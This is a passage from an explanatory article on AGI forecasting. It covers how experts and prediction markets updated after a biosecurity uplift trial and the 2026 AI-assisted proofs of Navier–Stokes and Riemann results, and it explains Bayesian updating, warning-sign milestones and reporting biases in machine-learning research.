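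If the conditional forecasts had been accurate, the new estimate would have been closer to 1.5%. The two groups were not the same people, and some in the second may not have heard about o3. Others may have expected better safeguards. The experts in the first study thought that if AI helped amateurs to make influenza virus, precautions could remove most of the extra risk, lowering the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that forecasters who predict updates of this size fully make them when the event happens.

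### When the result disappointed

Parry and colleagues also recorded how people responded to an actual result, which was disappointing. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Everyone had the materials and the internet, and one randomly chosen group could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

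Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language model group to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, but these groups of forecasters were too small for firm comparisons.

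Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

Nearly half of the forecasters didn't change their forecasts at all after a result that had surprised most of the original sample. This could be stubbornness, but it could also be reasonable, because the trial tested novices with models from a single summer, and the question was about 2028, when much better models should be available. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the language model group succeeded and 5% of the other group did, the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. Most forecasters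 treated the trial as relevant, but as only one of several things that determine the risk.

The trial also showed that a high test score can be a poor guide to performance on a related task. In April 2025 a language model could answer troubleshooting questions as well as leading virologists, but a few months later models of the same generation gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work. Forecasters who assumed that models able to answer the questions would also help novices made large errors.

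The forecasters who best predicted the trial's result did not see the danger very differently from the group as a whole. The 15 most accurate had a median risk estimate of 0.18% in the first survey, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and estimates varied widely in both groups. Accuracy on one near-term result was therefore little help in deciding whose view of the larger risk to trust.

### The Metaculus dates since 2024

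Both Metaculus dates for general AI moved later in 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ECMWF put its learned weather model into service and learned ensembles overtook physical ones on several measures. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI by December 2026. In the Metaculus list of June 2026, the date was June 2028. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030 in February 2025. Pages Longterm Wiki stored a year later show April 2033, and then September 2032.

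| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI, including robotics |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Probably August or September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

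For a year and a half, forecasters' median date for weakly general AI stayed almost exactly two years away. The passing of time may be enough to explain this, without any loss of confidence. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would appear before 10 September 2025. When that day passed without one, a consistent forecaster had to discard that 25% and scale up the rest in proportion. The new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, which is somewhere between December 2026 and October 2029. The median forecast in October 2025 was October 2027, well within that range.

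The three-year delay on the harder question is more likely to reflect a change of opinion, or a change in who was forecasting. The original forecast gave a 25% chance by October 2026, which was still in the future when the median reached 2033, so less of the original probability was on dates that had already passed. The robotics requirement may also matter, because a system that forecasts hurricanes or predicts protein structures is not progress toward a robot that can build a car unless the same research also improves robots.

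Some time after July 2026, both Metaculus dates moved earlier again, by about a year for weakly general AI and almost two years for general AI. The figures are published without an explanation. The change followed a period of rapid improvement in general-purpose models and came at about the time of the year's most striking results in research mathematics.

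## What did the mathematics results of 2026 do to expert opinion?

Unlike AlphaFold and GraphCast, the systems behind the mathematics results of 2026 were general-purpose language models, from the same families that people use to write software and summarise documents. Their proofs may therefore also be evidence about their other abilities. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how much extra training in mathematics the models had, which outsiders can't tell for several of them because they were unreleased.

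### From May to October

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the *unit distance problem*, which asks how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, OpenAI's system disproved the conjecture with a counterexample, a set of arrangements with more unit distances than Erdős had thought possible. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

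Anthropic then tried its language model, Claude, on the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In late July, the model's operator, Jarred Sumner, asked an unreleased version to settle it. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Claude tried more than 600 approaches and failed, but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic published that progress on 10 August. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, confirmed it using a more intuitive method and extended it.

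In early September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop infinite values after a finite time. One of OpenAI's internal models took 88 hours to solve it, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, and Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents were involved. In 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $1 million prize for each of the seven problems, the mathematician Alain Connes said that they were "totally inaccessible to computers".

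Two disputes followed, one about credit and one about correctness. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on similar questions with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, they released papers in which a smooth outside force makes some fluid equations fail after a finite time. OpenAI's result also involved an outside force, which the official problem statement allows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

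Mathematicians have been more cautious about the Navier–Stokes proof than Understanding AI and Mint, which both describe the problem as solved. Almost a month after the announcement, mathematicians were still checking whether the proof was correct. In early December they had less confidence in it than in the later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, according to a BBC report that the Israeli newspaper Globes summarised in *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. By then Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

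On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, counts 722 manuscripts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). He called that day arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. The number of results is a poor measure of their value, and mathematicians were still assessing their correctness and importance in late November.

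### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the usual estimate is too high by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is one million when x is one trillion.

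On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He also posted the proof, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude and said the method also proved a broader statement, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

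Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. His method builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there many times over, in the sense that x³ is zero three times at x = 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each accounts for M zeros, then

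N × M ≤ D, so N ≤ D / M

and a large M keeps the number of solutions small. Checking for repeated zeros requires calculus, which has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the note on his blog, thezvi. In it, Alpöge says he thought of combining two methods that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the full problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

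Claude had failed at the same problem in August. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. The later success could be due to a better model, Alpöge's guidance or OpenAI's result, and a single case isn't enough to separate their effects. The success is good evidence of what a leading mathematician and a language model can do together, but much weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

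### What the Lean check establishes

A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof using basic logical axioms. It rejects a proof that has a gap, even one that a person reading a long proof may miss. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, like any software, has had bugs, so people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages. The same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

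Even a flawless kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the Riemann Hypothesis. If Alpöge had mistranslated the hypothesis into code, Lean might have approved a correct proof of the wrong statement. Volunteers dealt with this by using a version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined, from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from 21 November, reports that two independent tools found an exact match between that version and Alpöge's theorem.

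The volunteers also checked the proof itself. Dozens of people compiled the code and produced the same raw proof file, which passed several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The raw file contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's program could interfere with the checkers. For the proof to be wrong, several independently written programs would have to contain errors that all let the same mistake through. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

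Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter version the next day, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT got favourable results from his own tests. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary, so the proof's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. Alpöge had written that a readable version would take more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologised.

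A Lean check establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that "why?" is the real question in mathematics and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that collected mathematicians' reactions. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand. None of these objections is about whether the proof is correct. Rubinstein has begun a readable account using AI models from three companies, but its 265 pages still have gaps.

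The check also can't show which ideas came from Claude. The evidence for that is Alpöge's account, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. His job and the timing are reasons to want a second source on how he and Claude divided the work, though they don't affect whether the proof is valid.

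The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. An award is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028, whatever the institute decides about AI.

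Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* credits the manuscript to two researchers and 12 years of work. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has many problems. If the manuscript turns out to be right, people were already close to proving the hypothesis by themselves, and Claude's contribution would be weaker evidence that it can do what people can't.

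### What people had expected

About five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao of UCLA, often described as the world's finest mathematician, said that the Riemann Hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and might be solved in 2050. He had given a reason in a March interview, saying mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Alpöge describes the proof as bringing together ideas from across number theory, which sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics. But Understanding AI cautions that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge how new its ideas are.

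Predictions on forecasting sites were closer than Tao's, but not by much. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035. A median nine years away implies about a 0.15% chance of a proof in any given week, assuming every week is equally likely. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters rarely revise their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035.

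Traders in small markets on Manifold, a prediction site, made similar forecasts. In April, the market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. In June, traders gave a 42% chance that an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035, according to CoinRithm, which collects market prices.

Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this one surprise doesn't show that their judgement was poor. A stricter question from Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system working independently would solve one of the problems and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. In early 2025, the median forecast from its 14 forecasters was December 2033. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet that standard because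 he guided Claude and has not published the proof in a journal.

A few people did better. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström recalls telling a seminar in September 2025 that he would bet on AI to solve the problem before a human did, although he gave no date. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz made an even-odds bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200. When many people make guesses, some will be right by luck, so these successes don't show that the proof was foreseeable.

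### Whose forecasts changed

In December 2025, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg saw a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He meant an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* said he was still "comfortable" with that figure in mid-September 2026, shortly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim. By the end of November he had raised it to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

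Inc. Russia reports Legg's change of view alongside the month's scientific results, including the Riemann proof, but doesn't quote him citing them as his reason. OpenAI's October release also came between his two statements, and general-purpose models continued to improve. The proof would in any case be only indirectly relevant to minimal AGI, which wouldn't have to do research mathematics because most people can't.

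Traders changed their minds far more about P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In a real-money market, they had put the chance that someone would resolve it before 2028 at 5%. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, they put it above 50%.

In terms of odds, Legg's estimate roughly doubled, from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, while the market's rose at least nineteenfold, from 1:19 to better than even. This is a rough comparison because it compares one person with a group of traders, and Mowshowitz thought the market had been too low before and then overreacted. Still, it fits the reactions to AlphaGo's win and AlphaFold 2, after which forecasts about the field itself moved much more than forecasts about general AI.

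Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI timeline before the Riemann proof. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI was five to ten years away. He defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics, as well as physical skill. He said current systems were "nowhere near" this, however many Erdős problems they solved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, reports in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) that by early June Hassabis was saying 2030, give or take a year. Marcus compared the two statements and agreed with the earlier one.

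In October, Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI could arrive in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In May he had called current agents practice for AGI. The outlet inferred this explanation from his earlier interviews, but it fits his remarks in January, when he explicitly discounted solved mathematics problems. He has also acknowledged that he uses some urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, so his public dates may not purely reflect his beliefs.

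The latest Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive probably date from August or September, so they can't show how forecasters responded to the October release or the Riemann proof.

### What people took the proof to mean

Most mathematicians first discussed the consequences for mathematics. Many existing theorems assumed the Riemann Hypothesis, and they no longer need that condition. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof and excited by it, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Live Science's essay on the proof argues that producing theorems will no longer be the bottleneck and the scarce skill will be judging which results matter.

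Bridson went further and, according to Globes, compared mathematics to the canary in the coal mine, an early sign of changes that will reach the rest of science and society. He mainly argues that the method will spread beyond mathematics. He expects AI to bring forward discoveries that researchers had thought were decades away, and he worries about whether such systems will act as people intend.

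AI-assisted results in physics could be hard to confirm. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several AI-assisted results from late November, including a possible framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a new way to define the Standard Model of particle physics. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, helped with both. A proof checker may find mistakes in a physical theory's mathematics, but only experiments can show whether the theory describes the world, and AI can't shorten the time many experiments take.

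Elon Musk made the boldest claim among people who work on AI, saying the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). Others objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years to learn about the world, and that driverless cars already carry passengers. LeCun's comparison is a strong argument against the claim that AI is now superior at everything, but a weaker one against forecasts that define AGI by non-physical tasks alone, as Morris and colleagues do.

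Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued for the bolder view. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he starts from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to excel at a hard mathematics competition for teenagers. He says the hardest competition problems already took more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or business. In his account, the models still lacked the specialised knowledge and the ability to act as agents that such work requires, and researchers largely supplied both over the next two years. Since the Riemann Hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, he concludes that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in those fields either. He says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He counts AI research among the easier fields, so he expects models to automate it.

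Wang's argument assumes that intellectual tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so a machine that can do the hardest one is intelligent enough to do all the easier ones. That was false for Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov but couldn't hold a conversation. It may be closer to true of language models, which already do many kinds of task. Even then, the remaining obstacles could be large, as they are in drug discovery.

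Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. His warning therefore does not require AI to become good at everything. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not an immediate danger, but the same process might soon produce something that is.

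Yudkowsky also argued for taking this result more seriously than the earlier ones because people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the warning sign. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for instance, imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove it. Until November, a sceptic could say that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, and that with hundreds of open problems to choose from, some successes were little evidence about the rest. Naming the problem in advance answers that objection, but a test chosen in advance can still turn out not to require the general ability that people expected, as Hofstadter's prediction about chess showed.

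Mowshowitz largely shares Yudkowsky's concerns but barely changed his mind. Although the timing surprised him, he felt only "a small lurch" because earlier advances in mathematics had already persuaded him. His reaction follows Yudkowsky's December 2024 advice to imagine hearing that AI had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and to react at once, since people would probably hear that news eventually.

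The newsletter Understanding AI left two possibilities open. The proof may be a sign that AI is close to the superintelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about. Or the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The newsletter added that even if the ability is narrow, the proof might foreshadow faster progress in AI because it resembles the mathematical work involved in improving AI models, but it concluded that nobody knows.

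Some people responded by asking AI to come up with important questions, not just answer them. Within a week of the announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann Hypothesis. Häggström considered this moving the goalposts. That charge is unfair to some who hold the view, because they had stated it earlier. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote in August that solving the hypothesis would not make a machine the equal of Riemann, who had to think of it. In January, Hassabis had said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. Their standard may still be too high for some definitions of AGI, since hardly any people could meet it, and Legg's minimal AGI would not need to.

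## How much should a success in one field change a forecast of general AI?

Around the time of the Riemann proof, Shane Legg raised his estimate for minimal AGI by 15 percentage points, while Zvi Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind. Both could have been reasonable, because how much someone should update depends on what they believed beforehand. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to calculate that amount.

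### A worked example

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, meaning that it will arrive within ten years. She then hears that an AI system built for one field has solved a famous problem in biology. She thinks such a success had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is near and a 50% chance if it isn't. The first figure is slightly higher because a world close to AGI probably has more money and talent in AI research. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

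Now suppose a general-purpose model solved the same problem. She thinks this had a 50% chance if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, her new odds are 1.25, and her forecast rises to 56%. This success moves her forecast much further than the domain-specific one, even though she considered it less likely if AGI is near (50% against 60%), because she thought it would be very unlikely if AGI is far away.

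Nobody can look up these percentages, and two experts who agree on every fact about a result may still disagree about how likely it would have been if AGI were decades off. Even a careful estimate can be badly wrong, as Hofstadter's was for chess. A forecaster can at least write down her numbers before the event, as respondents to the virology study in effect did, so that she can't adjust them afterwards to suit a conclusion.

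### Successes that everyone expected

If the forecaster was already nearly sure that a success was coming, its arrival can't teach her much. The probability that AGI is near *and* the success happens can't be larger than the probability that AGI is near, which sets a limit:

P(AGI near, given the success) ≤ P(AGI near) / P(success)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She gives some success a 95% chance if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it isn't, which makes 91% overall. If the success happens, her forecast should rise from 20% to 21%. Even if she had chosen a different pair of probabilities, her forecast couldn't rise above 20/91, or 22%, as long as the overall chance of success was still 91%.

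If the success doesn't happen by the date she had in mind, the ratio is 5/10 and her forecast drops to 11%. The table gives both outcomes for each success so far.

| Invented success | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if not | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a domain-specific system | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| By a general-purpose model | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
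| Almost certain beforehand | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |

In every row, the two later forecasts average exactly 20% when weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was. This average must always equal her initial forecast, because if she expected to end up with a higher forecast on average, she should already have raised it. Anyone who would treat a success as evidence that AGI is near must therefore treat its absence as evidence that AGI is further off.

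People easily forget that if a success would raise their forecast, its absence should lower it. If someone in 2018 would have taken fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021 as a sign of AGI, she should have lowered her forecast when that date passed without them. But newspapers don't report that a problem is still unsolved, so someone who changes her forecast only when she reads about AI will mostly raise it.

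A surprising success in one field isn't always informative about general AI. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures accurately years before AlQuraishi expected. If he had given that a 5% chance whether or not AGI was near, the likelihood ratio would have been one, and his AGI forecast should not have changed.

### One success among many fields

A success is also weaker evidence when someone picks it out afterwards from a long list of fields. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of a striking success in each of twenty scientific fields if AGI is near, and a 10% chance in each if it isn't. If a forecaster named one field in advance and AI succeeds there, the likelihood ratio is 2 and her probability that AGI is near rises from 20% to 33%.

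If she named no field and just hears that AI has succeeded somewhere, she has to work out how likely it was that at least one of the twenty would produce a success. Treating the fields as independent,

- if AGI is near: 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%
- if it isn't: 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 87.8%

The ratio is only 1.13, and her forecast rises to 22%. With so many fields, some success was likely in any case.

She would learn more by counting the successes in all twenty fields. If she found exactly one, her forecast should fall to 5%, because she would expect four if AGI is near and two if it isn't. Three successes would leave it at about 21%, and five would raise it to 58%. News coverage usually reports the successes but not how many fields were checked.

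The fields are unlikely to be independent, though. If they were, successes in five fields that she named in advance would each double her odds, taking her forecast to 89%. But if a single advance in method led to all five, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. In the extreme case, where success in the first field guarantees success in the others, her forecast should stop at 33%. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast both depended on deep neural networks and large public archives, so a forecaster who had already updated on the first should have updated less on the second.

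Developers also choose which problems to attempt. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind looked for problems with a clear score and plenty of data. A laboratory that announces its target beforehand may still have chosen it because current methods suited it. In that case, success was fairly likely even with AGI far away, so the likelihood ratio moves back towards one.

### Naming the warning signs first

Selection is less of a problem if independent people decide beforehand which successes would matter. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for this, named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts first list milestones on the way to some major event, then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they identify the canaries, which are the milestones that have many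 outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone suggest asking machine learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. They advise against asking the researchers directly what HLMI requires, since nobody is an expert on that.

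They tried the method on HLMI, which they define less strictly than AI Impacts does, as a system or collection of systems that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. They started from interviews with 25 experts in several disciplines and drew the map themselves. It gave three candidate canaries:

- *Variable binding*, which requires a system to represent the separate parts of what it perceives so that it can recombine them. They thought this underlies grammar, concept formation and mathematical reasoning.
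- *Flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it when new information arrives.
- *Positing unobservables*, the ability to reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

None of these is a success in a scientific field, so AlphaFold 2's scores don't directly show whether any of them has happened. Events since 2021 also show how hard such a sign can be to interpret. Language models now write grammatical text and prove theorems, both of which the map places after variable binding. Either the models have acquired variable binding or they didn't need it and the map was wrong, and nobody can tell which without an agreed test for it.

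Cremer and Whittlestone expected such problems. They warn that a poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several, and that new research can add arrows to the map and change which milestones count as canaries. They also point out that a canary may give no useful warning if the later steps follow at once, and that publishing a good map of the route to HLMI might help people get there faster. They still prefer an imperfect shared map to having each researcher rely on a private one.

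Another limitation of their method is that a milestone AGI needs may be a poor sign that AGI is near. Suppose that AGI can't arrive within ten years unless machines reach some milestone in the next five, and that they have an 80% chance of reaching it even if AGI is more than ten years away. By Bayes' rule, reaching it multiplies the odds by 100/80, which raises the invented forecast only from 20% to 24%. Missing it lowers the forecast to zero. Necessary milestones are therefore most informative when machines miss them. A good sign that AGI is near would be an event that rarely happens unless AGI is close.

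The same difficulty affects a suggestion in the LessWrong discussion *what achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*. A contributor proposed taking the reasons people give for thinking current methods won't reach human-level AI, and treating a counterexample to each as a warning sign. For example, if a sceptic says that current methods can't build good causal models, an AI that builds them would be a warning sign. This stops sceptics from changing their standard later. But a sceptic who names one thing AI lacks may think it lacks others too.

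Vague wording can also make a sign less useful. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested three signs, which he called canaries: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Language models now answer complex queries, but people can reasonably disagree about whether today's driverless cars count as fully autonomous.

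Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for naming signs, because missing a major change could harm society more than monitoring a few false alarms. That may be right for a government deciding what to watch, but a forecaster with a list of twenty signs has the same problem as with the twenty fields, since one of the signs will probably appear whether or not AGI is near. The Riemann Hypothesis avoided this better than most signs because it was a single problem with an exact statement.

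### Errors in the reported result

In practice, the forecaster has only a report of a success, and reports can be wrong. In the general-purpose example, the success has a 50% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it isn't. If there is also a 20% chance of an uncorrected false report when no success has occurred, the chance of hearing about a success is 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 60% if AGI is near and 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.1, so her forecast rises to 35%, instead of the 56% it would reach if she knew the success had happened.

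A few researchers have tried to measure how often such reports are misleading, which differs between fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion faster than standard software. Of the 82 articles they found that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard software. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak *baseline*, meaning that the standard method in the comparison was slower than it needed to be.

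One common mistake was to compare speeds at different levels of accuracy. Researchers typically train a network on the output of a very precise standard program, then report that the network is much faster. But the network is less accurate, and the standard program would also run faster if its users accepted a rougher answer. McGreivy and Hakim note that comparing a method with a less accurate run of itself could show it to be orders of magnitude faster than itself. The other mistake was to compare the network with an inefficient standard method when much better ones existed.

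They reran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The speed-up in the most cited article shrank from about a thousandfold to about sevenfold. Another article had reported a network as 12 times faster than standard methods, but it turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. Articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, so the largest reported gains tended to be the least reliable.

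McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that researchers had left out. They compared the 76 articles reporting wins with 60 about a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned relative speed or computing requirements. In the second, only 8% did, and only 12% of the articles mentioned them anywhere. A reader of this literature would learn about most of the wins and few of the losses, which is the same selection problem within a single field.

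The review covers only fluid equations and excludes weather models. GraphCast would still do well under the review's two rules, because its developers compared it with one of the best physical models and it was both faster and more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim cite CASP as an example to follow because its problem was unsolved, its answers could be checked, and biologists agreed that a solution would be valuable.

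Weak baselines exaggerate a new method's advantage by making the old method look worse than it is. *Data leakage* also exaggerates it, by letting a model benefit during testing from information that it wouldn't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a model that predicted whether patients had high blood pressure from inputs that included whether they were taking drugs for it. Leakage can be less obvious. If a hospital's training and test sets contain different images of the same patients, a model may score well by recognising the patients, then fail on new ones.

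Kapoor and Narayanan found that reviewers had identified leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers across 30 fields. These totals can't show what share of all research has the problem, because the list includes only papers in which someone looked for errors and found them. Kapoor and Narayanan add that leakage means the evidence for a claim is weaker than it seemed, but doesn't prove the claim false.

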